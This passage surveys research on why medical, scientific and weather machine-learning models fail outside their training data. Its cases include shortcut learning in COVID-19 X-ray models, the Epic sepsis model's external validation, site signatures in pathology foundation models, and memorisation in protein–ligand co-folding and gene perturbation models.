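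Many of the COVID-19 models in the previous section had worse training data, because their positive and negative images came from entirely different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly on the American set.

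DeGrave and colleagues then used three methods to find out what the models had learned:

1. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left/right markers and the edges of the image.
2. A generative network learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse, which shows what differs between the two sources. It made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed markers and borders.
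3. The researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

The swap is the best evidence of the three because it changes one suspected shortcut and measures the effect. A saliency map shows only which parts of the input the model is sensitive to, so a person still has to guess why.

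External validation can miss shortcuts that exist at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in either dataset. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy by guessing sex. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They could not say exactly how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts, so this conclusion is less certain than the measured drop.

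Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before they build a diagnostic model with it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" models, each designed to detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the shortcuts that researchers tested for.

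### Failures hidden in subgroups

Some shortcuts come from medical practice that is the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" were taken after this treatment. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse, and then miss emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet.

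In 2020 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this effect in a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure did not show how poorly the model performed on patients without a tube, who are the ones for whom a diagnosis would be useful. A test at another hospital would probably have given a similar average, because doctors there also use chest tubes. The researchers could see the difference only because they had labelled the tubes by hand, and most datasets lack such labels.

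### Underspecification

The same training procedure, run twice on the same data, can produce one model that works elsewhere and another that doesn't, which shortcuts don't explain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a study mainly by Google researchers, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

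Suppose that at one hospital every patient with pneumonia has a cloudy lung and was scanned on a portable machine, and that neither is true of anyone else. Let a = 1 for a cloudy lung and b = 1 for a portable machine, with 0 otherwise. A model that calculates w × a + (1 − w) × b is right about every patient at this hospital, whatever the value of w. If another hospital scans everybody on portable machines, the model with w = 1 is still right, but the model with w = 0 diagnoses pneumonia in every patient. Both models give the same outputs on the first hospital's data, so they can't be distinguished by testing on it. The random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a neural network's starting values, may determine which model the developers get.

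D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best test score requires a shortcut. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut could score as well, but the developers have no way of knowing whether their model uses the shortcut.

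To look for underspecification in medical imaging, health records and several non-medical tasks, the researchers trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models had nearly equal test scores but performed differently in stress tests, which check behaviour under conditions that matter in use. Distribution shift alone should have made all the models worse in much the same way.

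Some of these stress tests compared subgroups of patients or changed the conditions, such as the instrument used. Others altered a single input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For a hospital, this means a retrained model may need a new evaluation even if the developer used the same code and data and reports the same accuracy.

### The Epic sepsis model

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version of its sepsis model with data from 2013 to 2015 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021. They reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, and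 compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

At Michigan Medicine, Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents and other company data gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold Michigan used, the model had a specificity of 83%, a positive predictive value of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so in most of the other cases the alerts added little that doctors hadn't already acted on.

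Part of the gap was concept shift, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes while the Michigan researchers used criteria closer to clinical practice. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

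Another likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection, so some of its correct predictions could have been of something a doctor had already noticed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* notes that the Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. This made their test harder than Epic's but closer to the purpose of an early warning.

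The model has also done poorly at other hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations of its first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A higher rate of sepsis would not lower the AUC by itself. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems when patients are very ill, which would be a change in p(x | y).

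Epic released the second version in 2022, with a different type of model and the option of local tuning. Wong and colleagues ran both versions at their four health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, the second version's AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

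These results are good evidence that the new version ranks patients better. They don't show how much of the gain came from local tuning, because every site had tuned the model. Performance also still differed between hospitals. The model did best where sepsis more often began in the emergency department (71.5% of cases at Emory, 38.9% at Michigan), probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

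### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans the tissue slightly differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in its digital images. Pathology foundation models learn from very large collections of these images to turn each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Other researchers train simpler diagnostic models on the embeddings, so a flaw in one foundation model can affect many different tools.

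*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and found that their embeddings predicted the hospital more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, puts the accuracy of predicting the hospital at 93–99% for all but one of the ten models.

Some of the same researchers extended the work to 20 models and about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

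The researchers also calculated a robustness index, which measures whether patches with similar embeddings tend to come from the same type of tissue or the same hospital. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data generally did better (a correlation of 0.69).

A hospital's signature in an embedding becomes dangerous when the diagnostic model's training data link that hospital to a diagnosis, as Mount Sinai was linked to pneumonia. In one of the BIFOLD examples, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. The earlier study of ten models found more generally that misclassified images tended to resemble images of other cancers from the same hospital.

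*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a February 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, reports more encouraging results. Several foundation models still performed well under controlled changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. These findings may be compatible with those of Kömen and colleagues, because a controlled experiment can vary the stain independently of the diagnosis, whereas the most serious model errors they reported occurred when the two were linked.

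Researchers have tried to remove the signature at several stages:

- **Before the foundation model.** Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard.
- **After the foundation model.** Batch correction adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the errors without eliminating them, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that some loss of performance remained even with both kinds of correction together.
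- **During further training.** *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) adds a training step that penalises differences between scanners. It made the embeddings of five models more consistent and slightly improved their predictions of mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in the choice of lung cancer drugs.
- **When a new scanner arrives.** Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, use a single slide to estimate a scanner's effect. The method reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%.

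In Hou and Huang's preprint, most of the distance therefore remained, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee fewer wrong diagnoses. Their data came from *SCORPION* (2025), a collection of tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, so any difference between two images of one sample must come from the scanning.

It is less clear whether larger models will solve the problem. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more varied training data did best. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models under eleven realistic changes to the images. All twelve were more robust than an older type of network, but the mid-sized models did at least as well as the largest. Varied training data could explain both results, since large models often have more of it. Independent comparisons like the one by Yajnik and colleagues are valuable because Aignostics,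 one of the organisations behind the Kömen study, sells pathology software and uses the benchmark to promote its own model.

### Do the general remedies work?

Training on data from more hospitals may help a model work elsewhere. In Zech and colleagues' study, the model trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on one, though with 39 cases the difference could be due to chance. Their experiment with 20,000 patients shows how adding hospitals can also make things worse. Adding a hospital reduces the model's reliance on local quirks only if the hospital doesn't itself predict the disease, so developers need both cases and non-cases from every site, preferably in similar proportions.

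Harmonisation means adjusting the data so that different sites look alike, as stain normalisation does. It can't work when all the cases come from one source and all the non-cases from another, because removing the difference between the sources would also remove the difference between sick and healthy. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues rule out a popular group of automatic adjustment methods for COVID-19 X-rays. Another danger is that the adjustment can add information about the labels, as it did in the cancer microbiome paper.

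Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that the training data resemble the new hospital's patients. For covariate shift, the weight of each example is the frequency of similar patients at the new hospital divided by their frequency in the training data. If patients over 80 make up 10% of the training data and 30% of the new hospital's patients, each training patient over 80 gets a weight of 3. The method can't help with a group that is missing from the training data, and a group with very few examples gets such large weights that a handful of patients dominate the result. It also doesn't correct concept shift, because the old labels are still wrong for the new hospital.

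Domain-generalisation methods aim to make a model work at hospitals outside its training data. They train on data from several hospitals and penalise the model for relying on features whose link to the diagnosis varies between them. "WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" (2021) tested three such methods on tumour detection, using training slides from three hospitals. Ordinary training gave about 93% accuracy on new slides from those hospitals and about 70% on slides from a different hospital. None of the three methods beat that 70%, and the results varied widely between random seeds.

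Foundation models have since shifted the question to how much of the gap between hospitals a better embedding closes without any special method. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study, examines this question and treats better embeddings and special methods as complementary. Newer methods tend to adapt an existing foundation model. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings. They claim only that the resulting features may be more robust. The evidence for this newer work is better than it was for the methods in WILDS, but much of it concerns embeddings, and few studies have tested a corrected model in a hospital that was not involved in its development.

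### Local validation

If no method can guarantee that a model will work at a new hospital, each hospital has to check. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one successful external validation can't show that a model works in general, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

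Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further by proposing to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which a hospital periodically tests a model on its own patients. In the published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they point out that external validation is supposed to lead to studies of whether a model is useful in practice. Those studies are rare, so external validation becomes the final test before hospitals adopt a model.

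The sepsis model supports their main point. Equivalent alert thresholds differed so much between Michigan and Emory that a hospital that copied another's setting could have had far too many alerts, and it could have learned this only from local data. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them first.

Replacing external validation altogether is harder to justify, because a hospital choosing between products needs to know how they have performed elsewhere. Results from many sites also show how much performance varies and for which patients. The 2021 Michigan study was a local validation for Michigan, but other hospitals learned from it as an external validation.

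Small hospitals may also have too few cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. If a model catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. A hospital would need about 3,000 visits to get 100 cases at the average sepsis rate in Wong and colleagues' four health systems, and many more to check each age group separately. Hospitals with similar patients could pool their results if they agree on a definition of sepsis.

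Local validation also can't detect a shortcut that works locally. A model that recognises chest tubes will pass at a hospital where most of the recorded cases have them. To find the problem, the hospital would have to test the model separately on patients who had not yet been treated.

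## Have scientific models learned the science or memorised their training data?

A hospital can check a diagnostic model on its own patients, but a chemist who uses a model to predict how a new drug fits a new protein usually has nothing to check the answer against, because measuring the fit is the slow and expensive step that the model is meant to replace. The prediction is useful only if the model has learned something that holds beyond its training examples. The forces between atoms are the same everywhere, so a model that had learned them would also work on unfamiliar proteins. But a model can also score well by reproducing the most similar example in its training data, and a test set full of similar examples won't show whether the model has learned the forces or is copying.

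### What a co-folding model does

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Biochemists call such a molecule a ligand. A co-folding model takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, which is written as a line of text. Most also use the sequences of related proteins from a database. The model then predicts the position in space of every atom in the protein and ligand together. The best-known co-folding model is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, and others include RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and the Boltz series. All were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured.

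To score a prediction, researchers lay the predicted protein over the measured one and calculate how far each atom of the ligand is from its true position. If the distances for the n atoms are d₁ to dₙ, the root-mean-square deviation is:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n]

A prediction usually counts as correct if this is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

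The models look excellent by this standard. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite a success rate of about 81% for AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a common benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep-learning method. The traditional alternative is a docking program, which starts from a known protein structure, tries the ligand in many positions and scores each one with an approximation of the physical forces. When both methods are given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 succeeds in over 93% of cases and a standard docking program in about 60%.

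### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues wanted to know whether these results came from physics, so they changed proteins in ways that should stop the ligand from binding. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers picked the eleven amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced all of them, in three separate experiments:

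1. **Removal.** They replaced each one with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the groups that held ATP were gone.
2. **Packing.** They replaced each one with phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring, so the pocket was full.
3. **Inversion.** They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity, such as a large non-polar one for a small polar one.

They also ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms as the ligand moves in and out of the pocket. These give the probability that ATP stays bound. The table shows this probability alongside the predictions of the four co-folding models.

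| Change to CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound (simulation) | What the co-folding models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four found the right binding position, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
| Removal | 0.42 | All four kept ATP in the pocket in much the same position |
| Packing | 0.00 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left ATP entirely inside the pocket; AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it but kept it near |
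| Inversion | 0.00 | All four kept ATP in the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms |

The removal experiment is much weaker evidence of memorisation than the packing and inversion experiments. In the simulation, ATP still binds fairly often without the side chains, because it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in. With packing and inversion, ATP has no chance of binding in the simulations, and some of the predicted structures put two atoms in the same place.

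The models had been trained on the PDB entry for CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the experiments on another enzyme, MEK1, using a structure that was not in the training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again predicted almost the same position after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. After each kind of change, it kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct on the unaltered proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original place after the changes. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the loss of a binding site in some cases, but not nearly often enough.

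Changing the ligand gave more varied results. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase through its alcohol groups, and the researchers blocked these one at a time by adding methyl groups. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, to 0.06 with two and to zero with three. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out of its pocket gradually as methyl groups were added, and Boltz-1 did so more slowly. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, although in their own simulation the sugar was still likely to bind at that point.

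In another test they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With one group, all four models still put the molecule where ATP would go. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

One likely cause is the database search, which probably finds the same related proteins and known structures for the mutated sequence as for the original, so most of the model's input hasn't changed. The tests are also extreme. Drug developers don't replace eleven amino acids at once, and the results don't show how well the models handle a single mutation of the kind that makes a tumour resistant to treatment. A co-folding model also has to place the ligand somewhere, because it cannot output "does not bind". That doesn't explain why the model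 so often places the ligand in the ruined pocket rather than elsewhere on the protein's surface.

The models may still have learned some physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled the full range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate for several proteins, including structures it generates very rarely. The proteins' movements were physically reasonable, but Boltz-2 was biased towards states close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned physics and memorised examples.

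### How accuracy depends on the training data

Developers usually test co-folding models on structures published after a cutoff date. This prevents exact duplicates, but laboratories keep studying the same proteins, so a new structure is often a slight variation on an old one. The same problem arises when related patients appear in both the training and test sets.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much this matters. Its 2,600 complexes were all released after the training cutoff of the four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). They scored each complex from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the closest match in the training data. The score multiplies how much of the pocket the two complexes share by how far their ligands overlap in shape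 and chemical features when bound. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by half, the score is 40.

Success rates fell steadily with lower similarity for all four models. The trend held for large and small ligands, for different pocket sizes, and when the researchers kept only one complex from each group of near-duplicates. About 75% of the ligands had a similarity score above 50. In PoseBusters, 87% of complexes score above 50, so AlphaFold 3's success rate of 81% mostly measures performance on familiar cases.

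Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder, which could explain the falling success rate without memorisation. They gave a docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket, and it did about equally well at all levels of similarity. They also tried crude copying, laying each new ligand over the one in the closest training complex. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate under the 2 Å rule. The method can't be used in practice, because finding the closest complex required knowing the correct answer, but it shows how well copying alone can perform.

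More data of the same kind hasn't helped much. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more PDB entries to learn from than Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes had a close match in its training data, but it did not clearly improve on those without one. The models did somewhat better with ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as common cofactors, which suggests that a model needs training examples of a molecule in varied surroundings before it can place that molecule in new ones.

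### Which similarity matters

The validation of AlphaFold 3 treated a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matched a training protein, and used a comparable threshold for the ligand's chemical structure. Škrinjar and colleagues found that both thresholds miss many near-copies, because two proteins can have quite different sequences but almost the same binding pocket, and two ligands can have different chemical structures but bind in the same way. In their benchmark, the models usually found the right pocket even for unfamiliar complexes, but had difficulty placing an unfamiliar ligand inside it.

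Papers from the second half of 2026 partly disagree. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) mainly studied predictions of affinity, or how tightly a ligand binds. It grouped proteins into families by sequence and counted how many structures of each family were public by 2019. For Nesso-1, a recent affinity model, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was about 0.1 for proteins from families with very few structures and about 0.5 for those from families with the most. The ligand's similarity to known ligands made no such difference.

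Their baseline was a random forest, an older and much simpler method that used only the ligand's chemical features and the protein's amino-acid composition. They never trained it on the family they tested it on. In families with five structures or fewer, its correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. It also scored higher than Boltz-2 (0.51 against 0.31, on a different and smaller set of complexes), but that difference could be due to chance.

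Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues are cautious about using the word memorisation, because proteins in rarely studied families may be harder for other reasons. Their own data support this caution. A docking program that learns nothing from a protein's family placed 86% of ligands correctly in well-studied families but only 62% in families with a single structure. This seems to conflict with the docking results of Škrinjar and colleagues, although it is based on only 50 targets of each kind and a different definition of "unfamiliar".

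On the same 100 targets, Boltz-2 without the sequences of related proteins placed 2% of ligands correctly in the rare families and 66% in the common ones. With those sequences, its success rate rose to 46% in the rare families and stayed at 66% in the common ones. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from the missing sequences. The model didn't need them for the common families, presumably because it already had that information from training.

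Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, found no clear trend in accuracy with similarity to the training data. They tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes from families absent from its training data, all involving G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a large class of receptors that many drugs act on. Only 37% of its top-ranked predictions placed the ligand within 2.5 Å of its experimental position, and neither the receptor's sequence nor the ligand's chemistry predicted which ones. Boltz-2 did better on the same set, but most of the improvement was on the 73 complexes its developers had used for training. On the other 180, the two versions did not differ significantly.

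These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by sequence and chemical structure, measures that Škrinjar and colleagues had found inadequate. Predicting affinity is also a different task from predicting position, and knowing a protein's family may help more with affinity, since some families tend to bind their ligands more tightly than others. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell in advance whether a complex is too unfamiliar for a model to predict reliably.

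### Hundreds of new ligands for one protein

The best result for co-folding comes from a real drug project. Researchers in San Francisco were looking for molecules that block Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. They had measured hundreds of structures but not published them, so no model could have trained on them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 489 of these structures to test three co-folding models and a docking program, DOCK3.7, which received a measured structure of Mac1 with an earlier ligand.

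| Method | Ligands placed within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% |

AlphaFold 3's success did not depend on how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled those in its training data, and it placed some very dissimilar ligands to within 1 Å. This matters to chemists who already have a protein and want to know how new molecules will sit in it. For this task, co-folding was clearly better than docking.

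Mac1 itself was not new, however. Up to 326 of the project's earlier ligands were in public databases before the models' cutoff dates. Most of the new ligands belonged to a few chemical families, and many make the same few contacts with the pocket. A ligand with a new chemical structure can therefore still bind in a familiar way, and Kim and colleagues compared the ligands by chemical structure, not by how they overlap in the pocket. But recall of Mac1 complexes alone can't explain the results, since Boltz-2 had the latest cutoff and could have trained on the most Mac1 structures, yet it did worst of the three co-folding models.

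AlphaFold 3 did poorly at predicting how the protein itself moves. Some ligands change Mac1's shape, and co-folding should handle this better than ordinary docking because it can adjust the protein to the ligand. In 19 of the measured structures, a section of the backbone was twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in four. In another 20, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and it predicted none of them. It also predicted eight twists that did not occur. It still usually put the ligand in the right place, which fits the idea that it had learned typical contacts between ligands and pockets more than the forces behind them.

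### Predicting how cells respond

Models of cells face a similar test. Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to switch off a gene or increase its activity in thousands of cells, then measure the activity of every other gene in each cell. Perturbation prediction means predicting the result without doing the experiment. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far more than any laboratory could test. Several groups have trained foundation models on measurements of millions of cells, hoping the models will learn how genes affect one another and predict the results of experiments that haven't been done.

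Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with methods that a student could write in an afternoon. For pairs of genes they used an additive baseline. With activity measured on a logarithmic scale, its prediction for each gene is:

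Activity after changing A and B = activity after changing A + activity after changing B − activity in unaltered cells

On this scale, adding means multiplying the original quantities. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it sixfold. The baseline has no information about how A and B interact.

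The data came from an experiment in which biologists increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. This was also true with other error measures, and when the researchers looked only at the genes whose activity changed most.

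Biologists test pairs of genes mainly to find interactions, where altering both genes has an effect that their separate effects don't predict. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The additive baseline can't find any of them, by definition. The deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change from unaltered cells. For most measured genes, three of the foundation models made nearly the same prediction whichever genes had been altered.

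The researchers also used three other datasets to test the models' predictions for single genes that had not been altered in the training data. Here the baselines were a simple linear model and a constant prediction, the average of all the altered cells in the training data. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. Only another linear model, which used data from a separate experiment of the same kind, consistently beat the rest. A few thousand measurements of the effects of altering genes were apparently more useful than data from millions of unaltered cells.

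All four datasets came from cancer cell lines, which some developers leave out of their training data because these cells have many mutations. The researchers had their own code reviewed by the models' original developers, so they are less likely to have used the models badly. Other teams have reached the same conclusion, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

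### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of deep learning argue that the usual measures give high scores to the wrong predictions. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper mainly from the company Shift Bioscience, gives two reasons why a constant prediction of the average scores so well.

One reason is a shift that all the altered cells share. A common score correlates the predicted change from unaltered cells with the measured change. Suppose the editing procedure itself alters 500 genes in every cell, and switching off a particular gene alters 20 more. A model that always predicts the average of the altered cells will get the 500 right and score highly, even though its prediction is the same whichever gene is switched off. The other reason is that most genes hardly respond to any given alteration, so an error averaged over thousands of genes is small even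 if the prediction misses the few that do respond.

Mejia and colleagues propose measuring change from the average of all altered cells instead, and giving more weight to the genes that distinguish one alteration from the others. They also set the bottom of the scale at the average prediction and the top at a technical duplicate, which uses half of the cells with an alteration to predict the other half. No model can be expected to do better than such a repeat of the experiment. A follow-up preprint with some of the same authors has its conclusion in its title, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*.

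The criticism of the metrics is sound, and researchers on the other side of the argument have made a similar one. Under *Systema*, a 2025 evaluation framework that also tries to remove the shared shift, baselines built from averages still performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets. But the preprint's title refers only to "uninformative" baselines. The new scale gives the average prediction a score of zero or below by design, so beating it there is a modest achievement. The additive baseline is informative because it uses the measured effect of each gene, so beating the average does not overturn the result for gene pairs.

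*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three simple baselines on new cell lines, donors, genes, drugs and studies. Complex models did not consistently beat the linear baselines on broad trends, and the ranking changed with the metric. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine methods had a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and measured changes, but only about 35% of the 50 genes that a method predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. For pairs of genes, this overlap was below 20% for every method, even when both genes had appeared separately in the training data.

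In the drug tests, two of the nine methods correctly predicted the direction of a gene's change about 81% of the time on new compounds, but the changes they predicted were less than 30% of the true size. A linear baseline got the overall size about right but predicted the direction no better than chance. Which model is better depends on what the biologist wants to know, so a contest such as the Virtual Cell Challenge has to decide how to combine scores before it can pick a winner.

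*Where Simple Baselines Fail* calls the debate ill-posed. Across nine datasets, simple baselines had already nearly solved about 40% of the individual predictions, so no model could do much better on those. Averaging over all the predictions mixes these with others where the experiment shows a repeatable effect that no baseline explains. Comparing models on that second group would be more informative than another overall ranking. The evidence that deep models improve on simple baselines for single unseen genes is mixed, and the evidence that they can find surprising interactions between genes is poor.

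### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove certain events from the training data and retrain the model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, and then tested it on Category 5 storms. The retrained model was as accurate as before on ordinary weather but could not forecast the strongest storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other regions but could not extrapolate from weak storms. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) tested GraphCast,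 Pangu-Weather and FuXi, whose training data had not been filtered in this way. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, they had larger errors than the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

### When memorisation is good enough

A model that relies on familiar examples can still be very useful in drug discovery, because chemists often spend years on variations of one molecule for one well-studied protein. The Mac1 results suggest that co-folding works well in that setting. But a small chemical change sometimes makes a ligand bind differently, and a model that relies on its training data will probably miss the difference. Škrinjar and colleagues describe a case in which all four models built part of a molecule as its mirror image, perhaps because that arrangement resembled a ligand in the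 training data.

Published success rates are the wrong guide to a model's accuracy on a new kind of target. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues suggest first counting the public structures in the protein's family, and expecting accuracy in line with similar families. This is sensible and takes little effort, although the GPCR results show that no such count is reliable for an individual complex. The models' own confidence scores help in only some of these cases.

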